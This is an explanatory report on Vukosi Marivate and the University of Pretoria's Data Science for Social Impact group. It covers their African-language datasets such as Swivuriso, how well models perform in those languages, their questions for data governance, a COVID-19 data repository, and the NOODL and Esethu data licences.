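# Vukosi Marivate and the Data Science for Social Impact group on data and AI policy in Africa

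## Who are Marivate and the DSFSI group, and why do they work on African languages?

Vukosi Marivate is a South African computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which includes tasks such as translation and speech recognition. At the University of Pretoria, Marivate is a professor of computer science, holds the ABSA UP Chair of Data Science and leads the Data Science for Social Impact research group (DSFSI). The group builds datasets and software for African languages and studies how officials and researchers should use data about people. Marivate trained first in engineering, and BusinessTech's *Business Talk* (2026) lists two degrees in electrical engineering from the University of the Witwatersrand and a doctorate in computer science from Rutgers. Marivate has since joined a United Nations scientific panel on AI and the expert panel that advises South Africa's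 minister on redrafting the national AI policy.

On its website, Data Science for Social Impact divides its work into two strands. "Data Science for Society" is meant to improve data science methods and how decision-makers use the results; early projects dealt with education, public safety and energy. "Local Language Natural Language Processing" produces new tools, data and methods for African languages. The group calls the strands complementary because, while working on social problems, its members learned to treat users as part of the research and saw the systematic obstacles to doing good science in local languages. They then had to find other ways of getting data. For Sepedi, in 2020, the group started from a radio station's Facebook page rather than the kind of newspaper archive that researchers of English can download.

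In two talks that the University of Pretoria (2019) summarised, Marivate linked the strands by saying that data "more often than not, is about people", so society has to be part of the conversation about it.

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or annotation for building language tools, though it may have millions of speakers, as isiZulu does. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures that determine who may collect, use, share and delete data, and who is accountable for it. Data sovereignty is the claim that a country or community should have authority over the data it produces and the data that describe it. Extractive data practice means taking data from a community while most of the control and value goes elsewhere. An example would be a company that records villagers' speech, trains a product on it and keeps all the proceeds abroad.

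*Beyond the symbols*, the University of Pretoria's report of Marivate's inaugural address, describes several organisations that Marivate has helped to start or run. The Deep Learning Indaba is a grassroots African conference on machine learning that had 1,294 registered participants in 2025. Masakhane is a research community of more than 3,000 members who work on NLP for African languages, and Marivate co-founded its research foundation. Lelapa AI is a start-up that develops AI for African users. Marivate also directs the African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (AfriDSAI) at Pretoria, which develops methods for African conditions and supports African researchers.

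The organisations behind these ties have interests in the work. The bank ABSA sponsors Marivate's chair, and the partnership pays for research and for training data scientists, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate marks six years as ABSA Chair* (2024). Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which gains if readers conclude that foreign models serve Africans badly. On the company's blog, Shikwambane's *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (2026) draws that conclusion and recommends small, efficient models. Companies that build foreign models also provide funding. Google gave $1 million to support AfriDSAI's work, and the group acknowledges gifts from Google.org, OpenAI and NVIDIA. These companies have reason to want good African datasets, since they can train on whatever the group releases openly.

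### The argument for local tools and local builders

English is the home language of only 8.7% of South Africans, compared with 24.4% for isiZulu and 16.3% for isiXhosa, according to national statistics office figures cited in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026). Many people also speak English as a second or third language, so an English-only service would not shut out everyone else. But people can lose detail when they describe a symptom or ask about a crop disease in a second language. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026), which Marivate co-authored, cites rural health workers who struggled with untranslated guidelines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

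Speakers of African languages can also pay more for the same service. Language models process text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared how eleven tokenizers split equivalent text and found that isiZulu needed between 2.3 and 2.9 times as many tokens as English. At a fixed price per token, the same request therefore costs more than twice as much in isiZulu. It also takes up more of the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

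Large developers serve these languages poorly mainly because they train their models on web text, which contains little of them. In the inaugural address, Marivate said local African languages make up 0.02% of internet content, compared with 53% for English, and traced the gap to colonial rule, which taught people to look down on their own languages. Marivate compared the backlog to a high-interest credit card because it gets harder to fix the longer it is left. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2, a major non-English training corpus, and that this share leans towards Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans.

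The shortage is much worse for some South African languages than for others. Lombard and colleagues pooled and cleaned eight public text collections. They had about 390 training tokens per home-language speaker for Afrikaans, 22 for isiZulu, and fewer than one for isiNdebele, which more than a million people speak at home.

Local researchers should fill the gap partly because the work needs people who know the language well enough to spot errors. FLORES, a translation test that developers use worldwide, contained errors in Hausa, Sepedi, Xitsonga and isiZulu until a team that included Marivate had native speakers correct it. The work can also require new vocabulary. For AfriScience-MT, professional translators put summaries of 230 scientific papers into six African languages and coined terms where they found none. They reported that scientific text took up to ten times as long to translate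 as ordinary text, so the project gave up on translating whole papers.

This is good evidence for involving native speakers but weaker evidence for involving local institutions, because a company in California can hire translators too. To make the case for local institutions, Marivate also needs a premise about who sets the priorities and who keeps the skills afterwards.

### From 710 headlines to 3,000 hours of speech

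*Investigating an approach for low resource language dataset creation, curation and classification* (Marivate, Sefara and colleagues, 2020) describes an early project to sort Setswana and Sepedi news headlines by topic, starting from almost nothing. The team had no access to the public broadcaster's archive, so they scraped the Facebook pages of two of its radio stations, Motsweding FM and Thobela FM, and collected 219 headlines in Setswana and 491 in Sepedi. They read the headlines, chose ten categories that fitted both sets, such as crime, traffic and politics, and gave each headline one label.

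A few hundred headlines are too few for a program to learn which words go together. So the team used larger bodies of text, including Wikipedia, the Bible and the South African constitution, to train word representations, which are lists of numbers that place similar words close together. They then used these to create more training examples by replacing a random word in a headline with a similar one, and repeated this until the training set was twenty times its original size. For Sepedi, they also discarded any new headline whose overall meaning differed too much from the original.

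They tried four standard classifiers and tested each on headlines held back from training. The made-up examples improved most of them. The Sepedi model did best on general news, politics and legal stories. The Setswana model mostly learned to tell "General News" from "Other", because those two labels dominated its 219 headlines. They called the study work in progress, and its classifiers were modest. Its lasting contribution was the data, which they published along with the word representations.

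The project also relied heavily on a single collection, JW300, which supplied almost nine-tenths of the lines in the background text. By the time of *PuoBERTa* (2023), the group's follow-up language model for Setswana, JW300 was no longer openly available online, so the group had to publish a smaller Setswana corpus without it and report results for both versions.

Five years later, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) released *Swivuriso*, a dataset of 3,000 hours of recorded speech in seven South African languages from more than 2,300 speakers. Each language team wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in its own language to draw out natural talk about farming, health, money and transport. The researchers then measured the word error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model, before and after extra training on the new data. The rate fell from 223% to 13% in Setswana and from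 190% to 12% in Xitsonga. The initial rates could exceed 100% because, before the extra training, the model added words that nobody had said.

Those tests used recordings from the same collection, which makes the results look better than they would on other speech. On NCHLT, an older South African speech corpus, a model trained on Swivuriso got 29% of words wrong, compared with 14% for a model trained on NCHLT itself. The NCHLT model did far worse on Swivuriso, getting 71% of words wrong, so the newer recordings clearly cover a wider range of speech. *From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026) also used 50 hours of Swivuriso recordings per language to test a different kind of speech model.

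### How well leading models do in 2026

Part of the argument that African languages are neglected is out of date. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports its models' scores on a broad knowledge test in other languages as a percentage of their English scores. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. A gap of one or two points is hard to call exclusion, though Anthropic lists no South African language, and answering knowledge questions is easier than writing well.

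The most direct evidence for South African languages comes from AfriScience-MT. It translated scientific text into Sepedi and isiZulu and scored the output with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better. The version of NLLB here, Meta's dedicated translation model, has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

| System | English to Sepedi | English to isiZulu |
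|---|---|---|
| NLLB as released | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| NLLB with extra training on AfriScience-MT | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with ten examples | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with ten examples | 70.1 | 65.9 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that "in-domain data, not scale, is decisive". That is a fair reading of the Yoruba results, where the extra training lifted NLLB from 61.9 to 67.3, but not of the results for the two South African languages. For those, training on the new corpus added nothing that COMET could detect, and the small model that kept pace with GPT-5.4 came from Meta. COMET may not be sensitive enough to register better terminology. The researchers identify terminology as the main weakness in long documents, where mistranslated content made up 77–80% of the accuracy errors that their AI judges flagged. Bilingual scientists would need to read the output to settle the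 question, and the researchers leave that to future work.

Cheap models, however, do much worse in Kiswahili than in English. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on the Kiswahili needed for early reading lessons, such as spelling and word formation. Frontier models scored above 90%. The best model costing no more than ten US cents per million tokens scored 96.4% in English and 69.6% in Kiswahili. The best model small enough for a phone or tablet scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. The researchers asked their questions in English, so a child or teacher writing in Kiswahili would probably get worse results. Kiswahili also has far more text online than most South African languages.

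Results for speech are similarly split. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that Google's Gemini correctly identified the African language being spoken 96% of the time. Two open models from the Qwen family did so 2% and 4% of the time, and the open models' transcriptions were close to useless.

### Whether general models will close the gap anyway

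Even so, a sceptic could argue that the problem will solve itself. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely follows a language's share of web text (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share). They also found that the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with each round of releases. Locally adapted models often do much worse than frontier models. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of knowledge about Nigeria, frontier models did worse in Nigerian languages than in English, but two small models adapted for African languages were far weaker.

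Lombard and colleagues at the University of Cape Town built MzansiLM, a small language model with 125 million parameters, to cover all eleven of South Africa's official written languages. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) reported that it had beaten larger global systems. That result was for one narrow task, turning structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, and the larger systems were older open models. MzansiLM performed near chance on reasoning tasks. Lombard told the magazine that the model "is not a chatbot" and that others should adapt it for specific jobs.

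The sceptic's case is strong for widely spoken languages and for people who can afford the best models, but weaker elsewhere. Adapting an open model can help when the base model is good enough. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested models on checking health claims in isiZulu against supplied evidence. After seeing three examples, a 14-billion-parameter model with extra African-language training scored 81.8, while a general open model nearly twice its size scored 67.2. With no examples, the adapted model scored 34.5, below the general model, so it suits developers who know how to prompt it. The advantage may not last, because small general models will improve too.

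A more durable reply is that someone has to check how well the models work. Neither Anthropic's table nor AfriScience-MT covers isiNdebele or Tshivenda, and a developer who wants to know how a model does in those languages needs test data that native speakers have written or corrected. The phrase "without local work" is also questionable, because Swivuriso is free for any company to train on. If next year's general models transcribe Tshivenda well, recordings from Pretoria may be part of the reason, though outsiders will have trouble telling.

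In the inaugural address, Marivate argued that talent and ideas in Africa "are constrained by access, mentorship and institutional support", and that money for students and early-career staff would build lasting ability. This case for local capacity does not depend on benchmark scores. A perfect isiZulu model from abroad would give South Africans a better service without giving them more say over it. How much that matters depends on what one thinks people are owed when others build models with their data.

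## What do they ask of governments and data scientists in governing and sharing data?

Marivate's main argument about data governance is that policymakers and data scientists each have blind spots, so neither group can govern data alone. Marivate set this out in a policy brief, *More Than Just a Policy* (2022), and expanded it the next year in a working paper of the same name. Both were for the African Economic Research Consortium, a research organisation in Nairobi. The paper is also a chapter in *Data Governance and Policy in Africa* (2023), edited by Ndemo, Ndung’u and colleagues.

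Policymakers often do not know which decisions data scientists make while building a tool, or how those decisions affect people. Data scientists can miss the legal duties and the people around the tool. Organisations also put tools into use before governments have written rules for them. Marivate is asking for more than tighter restrictions. In the brief, he also complains that some governments have put off setting clear rules, which he says would let people use data to improve public services and build local businesses.

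### Nine questions for a data project

Marivate's chapter covers three stages of a data project and poses three questions about people at each.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Where do the data come from? Why did someone collect them? Whom do they describe? |
| Modelling | How does the team make its modelling choices? Who has the skills to model? Which models suit this use? |
| Presenting and deploying | What decisions will people make with the model? What does the team choose to show? How will it keep the model up to date? |

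If a bank trained a model on loan records from the 1950s to help decide who gets credit today, the model could learn to discriminate. In many countries, those records reflect lenders' prejudices about race and gender. South African records would date from the first years of apartheid. Adding more records from the same period would not help, because data can represent a population accurately and still reflect discrimination. Someone at the bank has to ask how the records came about, which takes some knowledge of history as well as statistics.

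Why data was collected matters because people may have agreed to one use but not another. A city might record bus passengers' transactions to run its transport system, then use those records to target the passengers with advertising. The original terms may not cover this, and passengers may object.

Sometimes the data exist but officials will not release them. Marivate gives the example of total municipal water use by ward, which people might expect to see in an area with shortages. Officials may resist because they lack the staff to maintain the data, earn fees from selling them, or are wary of transparency.

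Marivate argues that bias can come from modelling as well as from data. Researchers have found biases in models compressed to make them smaller, and a model built on an older one can inherit its faults. Marivate therefore wants teams to document their modelling choices. Organisations also need people with the right skills. Some automated hiring systems have discriminated against applicants, and Marivate doubts that many of the organisations using them have anyone who can test for this. The large technology companies tend to keep business offices in Africa and build their core products elsewhere. Where police use facial recognition, the modelling team and the officials in charge should consider what harm an error could do before they choose a model.

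A sound model can still do harm if people misread its output or if officials hide results they dislike. Marivate cites decision-makers who distorted COVID-19 data and censored researchers. Models also become less accurate as the world changes and as people respond to them, so an organisation that uses a model needs a procedure for catching errors before they grow.

The main strength of these questions is that a manager with no statistical training could ask most of them. They are less helpful for deciding what to do with the answers. Marivate does not say whether the bank should throw out the 1950s records, correct them, or use them and then check the model's refusals by race and gender. The paper is also a literature review and reports no trial in which an organisation used the questions, so it gives no evidence on whether they catch problems that an ordinary project review would miss.

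### Regulators, treaties and the lessons of earlier technology projects

Marivate compares data science with finance, where most countries have regulators whose boards include experts. These experts define good practice, limit what firms may do, and set penalties for breaking the rules. But many of the people who approve data products see a black box that takes in data and "magically" produces answers. Marivate wants basic regulation so that the right questions are asked during development, and officials who know enough to judge the answers.

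The comparison with financial regulation is a better argument for expertise than for a single data regulator. A financial regulator supervises a fairly well-defined set of firms, whereas hospitals, municipalities, shops and police forces all use data products, and one regulator would struggle to understand all of them. Marivate does not say whether a new body should regulate these products or whether existing regulators should do so with better-trained staff.

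Marivate writes that about 52% of African countries had data protection laws, and that by June 2020 only eight had ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data. Marivate argues that without wider ratification, organisations working across borders have no common view of how to deploy data tools. The ratification count was already old when the paper came out, and the treaty entered into force in June 2023 after a fifteenth country ratified it. Ratification is also weak evidence of enforcement.

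Good privacy laws would not be enough for Marivate, because privacy covers only some of the choices in the table. For example, a company could have lawful consent for every record it holds and still build a model that nobody checks after launch.

Marivate also thinks data science is repeating the mistakes of an older field, information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), which applied computing to problems in poorer countries. Outside practitioners would "drop in, deploy and then leave". After many failures, the field learned to design systems with the people who would use them. Marivate sees the same habit in organisations that hand data scientists a problem and a dataset and expect a solution back. Marivate credits AI researchers with debating fairness and harm, but thinks policymakers have mostly stayed out of that debate. The paper calls this comparison a case study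 but does not examine any particular project, so readers cannot tell how much participation a system needs or which failures participation would have prevented.

The paper ends with three recommendations:

- African governments should work together to put data governance policy into practice.
- Public bodies and companies should consult data scientists about risks beyond privacy.
- Data scientists should treat policy as part of building a tool, even where the law has not caught up.

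These recommendations are much vaguer than the nine questions. They include no budget, deadline or institution to take charge. Consulting data scientists is also risky because, as Marivate warns earlier in the chapter, they may shape data governance around private incentives. Governments that rely on industry experts to regulate finance have the same problem. The ICT4D comparison suggests that involving the borrowers and bus passengers as well would help, but the recommendations leave this out.

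### The COVID-19 repository and dashboard

Marivate had already run into these problems in March 2020, when South Africans had two main official sources on the spread of COVID-19. The National Institute for Communicable Diseases published an infographic showing the regions affected and the numbers of tests, confirmed cases and deaths. The health minister announced new cases in prose on the health department's website, with details such as patients' ages, gender and travel history. Someone had to extract the figures from both sources before a computer could analyse them.

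*Use of Available Data To Inform The COVID-19 Outbreak in South Africa* (Marivate and Combrink, 2020) describes how DSFSI members and volunteers took the details from the announcements, checked them and stored them as machine-readable tables on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. They linked the tables to a public dashboard with national and provincial figures. Anyone could report an error or propose an addition, and the group reviewed each change before accepting it. On the page for the *Coronavirus COVID-19 (2019-nCoV) Data Repository for South Africa*, the group asked volunteers to "adopt" particular files. An open licence let others reuse the data.

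The dashboard had 58,169 users between 17 March and 18 April 2020, and at least 200 people copied the repository. *Spatial analysis and prediction of COVID-19 spread in South Africa after lockdown* (2020) took its case counts from the group, but needed a University of Cape Town dashboard to fill gaps and correct anomalies in the provincial figures.

Marivate and Combrink group the failures they met under access, integrity and data management. Poor access meant people had to visit several platforms and then convert what they found. The integrity of the case records suffered between 23 and 25 March, when the official count rose by 435 but the new cases came without ages, gender, travel history or type of transmission. Data management was weakest for hospitals. Some public records of their locations, contact details and facilities were more than two years old when people needed to know where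 to get tested. Seven of the repository's fifteen datasets were about hospitals.

The volunteers could fix only some of this. When the paper was written, they had dealt with 26 requests for improvements to the data or dashboard, and 17 remained open. Most of the open requests needed more information, including details that the authorities had not made public. Volunteers can reformat published data but cannot supply what a government withholds or never records. This is the project's best evidence for Marivate's view that governments have to change their own practice.

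Marivate and Combrink proposed that public bodies look after their data before an emergency, ask the people who use the data what they need, and cooperate across organisations. The group also began a similar collection for the rest of Africa. It talked with the institute and the health department, but the paper does not report any resulting change in what they published. The Free State health department did take Combrink on secondment to help with data science and disease surveillance, according to BigDataSur's *Africa's Responses to COVID-19* (2020).

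The usage figures show that people wanted the data, but not that the dashboard helped anyone make a better decision. The average visit lasted less than a minute and a half. *Data Science Journal* published the work as a "practice paper", which fits an account of one project with no comparison group.

### When sharing exposes people

Marivate and Combrink wanted more detail about each case, but that detail can identify patients. In a province with only a few cases, neighbours might recognise someone from their age, gender and recent trip abroad. The minister had already announced such details, but a permanent table makes them easier to search and to combine with other records. Marivate and Combrink do not discuss this risk, which falls under Marivate's later question about whom the data describe.

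One way to reduce the conflict is to publish totals openly and give only approved researchers access to individual records. Marivate's water example already uses totals by ward. Outsiders would lose some of the data that made the COVID-19 repository useful, such as the exact ages of people who tested positive. Age bands would still allow most of the analysis, provided each band contained enough people.

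The African Union makes similar recommendations in its Data Policy Framework, which its Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. The framework recommends openness where governments can preserve anonymity, and open data standards that would give African researchers and entrepreneurs access to non-personal data and "certain categories of personal data". It also recommends that member states pass data protection laws, set up independent and well-funded data protection authorities, and ratify the Malabo Convention. The African Union expects countries to carry out these recommendations at different speeds. Marivate's working paper, which appeared a year later, also calls for governments to work together, but it does not discuss the framework's more detailed recommendations for doing so.

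South Africa has binding rules in its Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). According to *Scaling AI for SMEs* (Deshpande and Leering, 2026), a report for the mobile operators' association GSMA, the act governs consent and data quality, requires security measures and documented accountability, and controls transfers of personal information abroad. It also restricts automated decisions that have legal or other significant effects on people. An independent Information Regulator oversees the law, and the maximum penalty is 10 million rand, or about $600,000.

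The government has since finalised a National Policy on Data and Cloud, which covers data infrastructure and where data should be kept. But much of the gap Marivate described was still there in 2026. Deshpande and Leering heard from the people they consulted that enforcement was uneven, and found no official guidance on how POPIA applies to AI systems and no code of conduct for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. A bank with a model trained on 1950s loans would have to follow the rule on automated decisions, but would get little official help in working out how.

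Two of the report's other findings closely match Marivate's questions. In a February 2026 survey of 200 small and medium-sized businesses that already used AI, 44% shared data with outside organisations under formal agreements and another 23% did so under service contracts. But in the report's four case studies, the consent arrangements and sharing contracts predated the AI products that companies later built on the data, which is the same problem the bus passengers had. South Africa also had no requirement to evaluate a model's performance after deployment, so each company still decided for itself who would keep its models up to date. The survey covered only formal businesses, and Deshpande and Leering expect the gaps to be worse among businesses with less capacity.

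Deshpande and Leering want formal arrangements for large institutions to share data with smaller firms, with incentives for the large institutions to take part. GSMA's members are among the companies that hold such data, so they have a reason to prefer incentives to a legal duty. For public data, a duty to publish in a usable form is still missing. POPIA limits what a health department may do with patients' information, but it would not stop the department from publishing the figures for a future epidemic as an image.

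## Who should control African language data and share in its value?

Data protection law covers people whom a dataset can identify. It does little for the speakers of a language as a group, who may help build a product and receive none of the income. Whether they benefit depends largely on the dataset's licence, which sets the terms for its use by others. Marivate contributed to two licences meant to return some of the value, but the DSFSI group released its 3,000 hours of South African speech under an ordinary open licence.

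### The argument against extraction

The case against extractive data practice has four steps:

1. African communities supply text and speech, often for little or no money.
2. Companies elsewhere capture most of the value, because they have the computers, capital and staff to turn data into products quickly.
3. Fully open licences let them do this without giving anything back.
4. The terms of use should therefore return money, other benefits or control to the communities.

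Marivate's fullest statement on the subject is *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024), an article written with Chijioke Okorie, who leads the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria. The article discusses MakerereNLP, a project that collected East African text and speech, some of it from unpaid volunteers. The project's licence allows commercial use, so a company could use the data in products it sells to the people who donated their voices.

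Okorie and Marivate accept that communities supply the data and that open licences permit one-sided use. They are more tentative about who captures the value, describing what could happen without naming any company that has done it. They want licences that fit the people involved, some of whom may want money and others only acknowledgement. They credit openness with helping African NLP research to grow and say they have no wish to discredit it. In his inaugural address, as reported by the University of Pretoria, Marivate called for discussions about "equitable licensing" to protect the sources of data and "balance the power dynamics".

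*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) puts more weight on the claim about value. In one of its stories, African researchers build datasets for 20 languages, and their funder places them in the public domain. A global technology company then uses them for a translation tool that local schools and start-ups cannot afford. The stories draw on conversations with people in the field between 2019 and 2024, but the article does not identify a real case in which this happened.

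The word "extraction" can also mislead, because a company that copies a dataset leaves the original in place. Tarkowski (2026) argues in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that the harm is to competition, because a rich company can take the market before local developers have the means to use the same data. This is plausible, but the harm falls mainly on local developers, while local speakers might get a good product sooner. Anyone arguing on behalf of "the community" has to specify which of these groups they mean.

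In separate work with Marivate and with Omino, Okorie has used a South African court case to defend unequal licence terms. In *Blind SA* (2022), the Constitutional Court found that copyright law could not treat people with visual disabilities as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. Okorie and Omino reason that a licence should not treat a Kenyan research group and a multinational as equals either. The parallel is imperfect, because the court removed a barrier for people at a disadvantage, whereas a tiered licence adds one for those with an advantage. A tiered licence may still be fair, but it needs a separate justification.

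The wider debate is about why people in Africa share data or refuse to. In *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*, Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021) object to accounts that mostly blame a lack of training and technology. They interviewed ten African data experts and built fictional characters around problems that at least three of them had raised. They trace the difficulties to unequal power, too little investment in trust, and disregard for local knowledge. They also cite research in which only 19.4% of South African researchers said they shared their data, and fear of misuse was among the reasons for not sharing. On this account, refusing to share can be a sensible response to past treatment. However, ten interviews cannot show how common the problems are, and although the paper calls for giving priority to the communities that supply data, its evidence comes from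 experts.

### When African researchers need other people's texts

Copyright creates the opposite problem for African researchers, who often need text that someone else owns. When researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for its language data, it replied that models trained on the data could make money, so they would need a licensing agreement first. The copyright holder of JW300, the collection of religious translations that DSFSI's first headline project relied on, withdrew it from public use. Marivate had already raised the issue of access in *NLP and TDM in Africa* (2023), a talk on the data needed to translate public-interest information into African languages.

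The broadcaster's argument is uncomfortably close to the case against extraction, because the broadcaster also holds something valuable and wants a share of what others earn from it. Okorie and Marivate recognise that the broadcaster wants income, researchers want to copy and adapt freely, and people who share a language do not want to be priced out of tools built on it. They quote an Igbo saying about how easy it is to ask for things from someone else's bag, which could also apply to DSFSI's own scraping of radio stations' Facebook pages.

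Okorie and Marivate think copyright and privacy law may need reform, but they expect reform to be slow. They suggest that, in the meantime, dataset owners change the terms of existing open licences by contract.

### The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License

Okorie and Melissa Omino, of Strathmore University in Kenya, led work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in 2024. *NOODL*, a page from CIPIT, Strathmore's centre for intellectual property and technology law, lists DSFSI as a drafting partner. The paper on the Esethu licence, described below, cites Marivate as one of NOODL's six authors, and Okorie and Omino acknowledge Marivate's input. Their work received funding from the Mozilla Foundation and from Meta, the kind of company the licence would charge.

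CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* describes how NOODL sorts users by location. A citizen and resident of a developing country, meaning any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use, change and share the data for free. These users must credit the creators and release any adapted version under the same licence or a compatible one ("share-alike"). They must also keep the data within developing countries, and check where a recipient is before sending the data anywhere else.

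Users in rich countries must also credit the creators and share alike, but they have to pay royalties or provide another benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider decides what to ask for, which could be money, access to computers, training or a role in building the product. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the right to use the data, but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes too rich to count as developing, its users have five years to comply before they risk liability.

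Commentators disagree about how far NOODL restricts commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell what they make only outside those countries, and CIPIT describes the same limit. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, a Kenyan start-up could sell a Dholuo transcription service in London but not in Kisumu, where people speak Dholuo. The rule would spare speakers from paying for products made from their own words, but it would also block the local businesses that the licence is supposed to help.

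According to Tarkowski, NOODL covered one dataset by April 2026. That dataset, *DhoNam* (2025) from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, contains 51 hours of sentences read aloud by 59 Dholuo speakers in Kenya. People who helped create it chose the licence after workshops on the alternatives, which is better evidence of consent than a box ticked on a website.

The licence obliges users in rich countries to provide a benefit, but the dataset's datasheet says only that they "are encouraged" to form partnerships that might offer scholarships, jobs or language tools. It sets no price, so a foreign company that wanted to comply would have to ask Maseno what it owed. The datasheet also forbids users to re-share the data, which the licence allows within developing countries.

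### The Esethu Framework

Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) modelled *The Esethu Framework* partly on NOODL but set different boundaries. Most of them work at Lelapa AI, the start-up Marivate co-founded, and Marivate is a co-author representing both the company and DSFSI.

The Esethu licence sets different terms for non-commercial and commercial use. Anyone in the world may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence with credit and share-alike conditions. A business must request a separate commercial licence and pay a fee, which the licensor waives for African entities. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates outside the continent but its largest shareholding is African.

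This test gives odd results in some cases. An American-owned company with its headquarters in Nairobi would pay nothing. A Lagos start-up that moved its registration to Delaware to attract investors could lose the waiver if those investors held the largest stake. Lelapa AI would qualify for the waiver, so its founders have a commercial interest in a rule under which only their foreign competitors pay.

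Esethu provides more clearly for reinvestment than for community control. Under the commercial agreement that governs the fees, all proceeds go to one of the two parties, which may spend them only on producing more isiXhosa data, or data in another African language if both parties agree. Speakers therefore benefit through paid work on the next dataset and any resulting tools. Those who recorded the first dataset received a fee for their time but get no share of later income. The two parties also decide what to make next, and isiXhosa speakers have no vote under the published extracts.

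Its first dataset, ViXSD, has ten hours of isiXhosa from eight people reading a government magazine. Extra training on it cut a Meta speech model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that revenue would pay for less than two more hours of speech in the year, so the projection must depend on assumptions not stated in the paper.

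### One dataset under three licences

Suppose a university has 100 hours of recorded isiXhosa speech and is choosing among these two licences and CC BY, the ordinary open licence that DSFSI used for Swivuriso. CC BY allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit.

| User | CC BY | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Makhanda writing a thesis | Free | Free; must share adapted data under NOODL terms and keep it in developing countries | Free; must share adapted data on the same non-commercial terms |
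| South African start-up selling transcription to clinics | Free | Free, but on Okorie and Omino's account it could sell only outside developing countries | Needs a commercial licence; no fee |
| Californian company adding isiXhosa to a voice assistant | Free | Must provide an agreed benefit before use | Needs a commercial licence and pays a fee |

All three licences require attribution. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Californian company would pay $20,000 a year and that new speech costs $200 an hour to record and transcribe. Under Esethu, the fee would pay for another 100 hours, doubling the dataset in a year. Under NOODL, the university could ask for the same sum, or for computing time or a joint project instead. Under CC BY, the university would receive only attribution.

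NOODL and Esethu also differ for academics abroad. A researcher in Edinburgh would owe a benefit under NOODL but not under Esethu. The same would probably apply to an isiXhosa speaker from the Eastern Cape studying there, since NOODL's free tier is for people who are citizens of a developing country and also live in one.

### Would companies pay?

In reality, the Californian company could use Swivuriso, which contains 504 hours of isiXhosa that it can use commercially for free, about 50 times as much as ViXSD. Marivate co-authored both datasets. Because Swivuriso is free, foreign companies have little reason to pay for ViXSD.

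Dholuo has the same problem. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo speech with no conditions on use, though volunteers had validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announced another openly licensed collection that includes Dholuo. Buyers will pay for a small dataset with conditions only if it has something the free ones lack, such as medical conversations or a rare dialect.

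A company could also use the data without telling anyone. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace, let alone sue, people who ignore the licence. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets. NOODL's automatic loss of rights works only if someone notices the breach, and Esethu relies on businesses asking for a commercial licence. Both would probably influence large companies with cautious lawyers more than companies willing to take the risk.

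Restrictions can also split up data that is already scarce. A researcher who merged and adapted DhoNam and ViXSD would have to release the result under both NOODL and Esethu's non-commercial licence, but their terms conflict. Okorie and Omino accept that more licences will mean more confusion, and want tools for checking whether licences are compatible. Tarkowski sees some of the friction as useful, since a foreign user who has to contact the provider learns that there are people behind the data. This is a fair point about a company that plans to build a product, but it is less convincing for a foreign student who wants to run a quick test.

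It is also hard to define who would receive the benefit. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Omino distinguished language communities, which preserve a language, from data communities, which create datasets. For example, millions of people speak Dholuo, but 59 of them recorded DhoNam. NOODL lets the dataset's provider set the terms, so ordinary speakers have a say only if the provider gives them one, as Maseno tried to do.

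So far, there is no public record of either licence returning money. In an assessment commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski reports no payment or other benefit from a user in a rich country, and says the benefit-sharing rules still need more detail and examples. Rajab and colleagues give projected revenue but report no actual sales.

### Who pays for the data

Much of the money for African language datasets comes from abroad. The Gates Foundation and Meta funded Swivuriso, while Mozilla and the German development agency GIZ supported DhoNam. Swivuriso is part of African Next Voices, a project that released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages for developers to use, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). DhoNam and ViXSD together contain about 61 hours.

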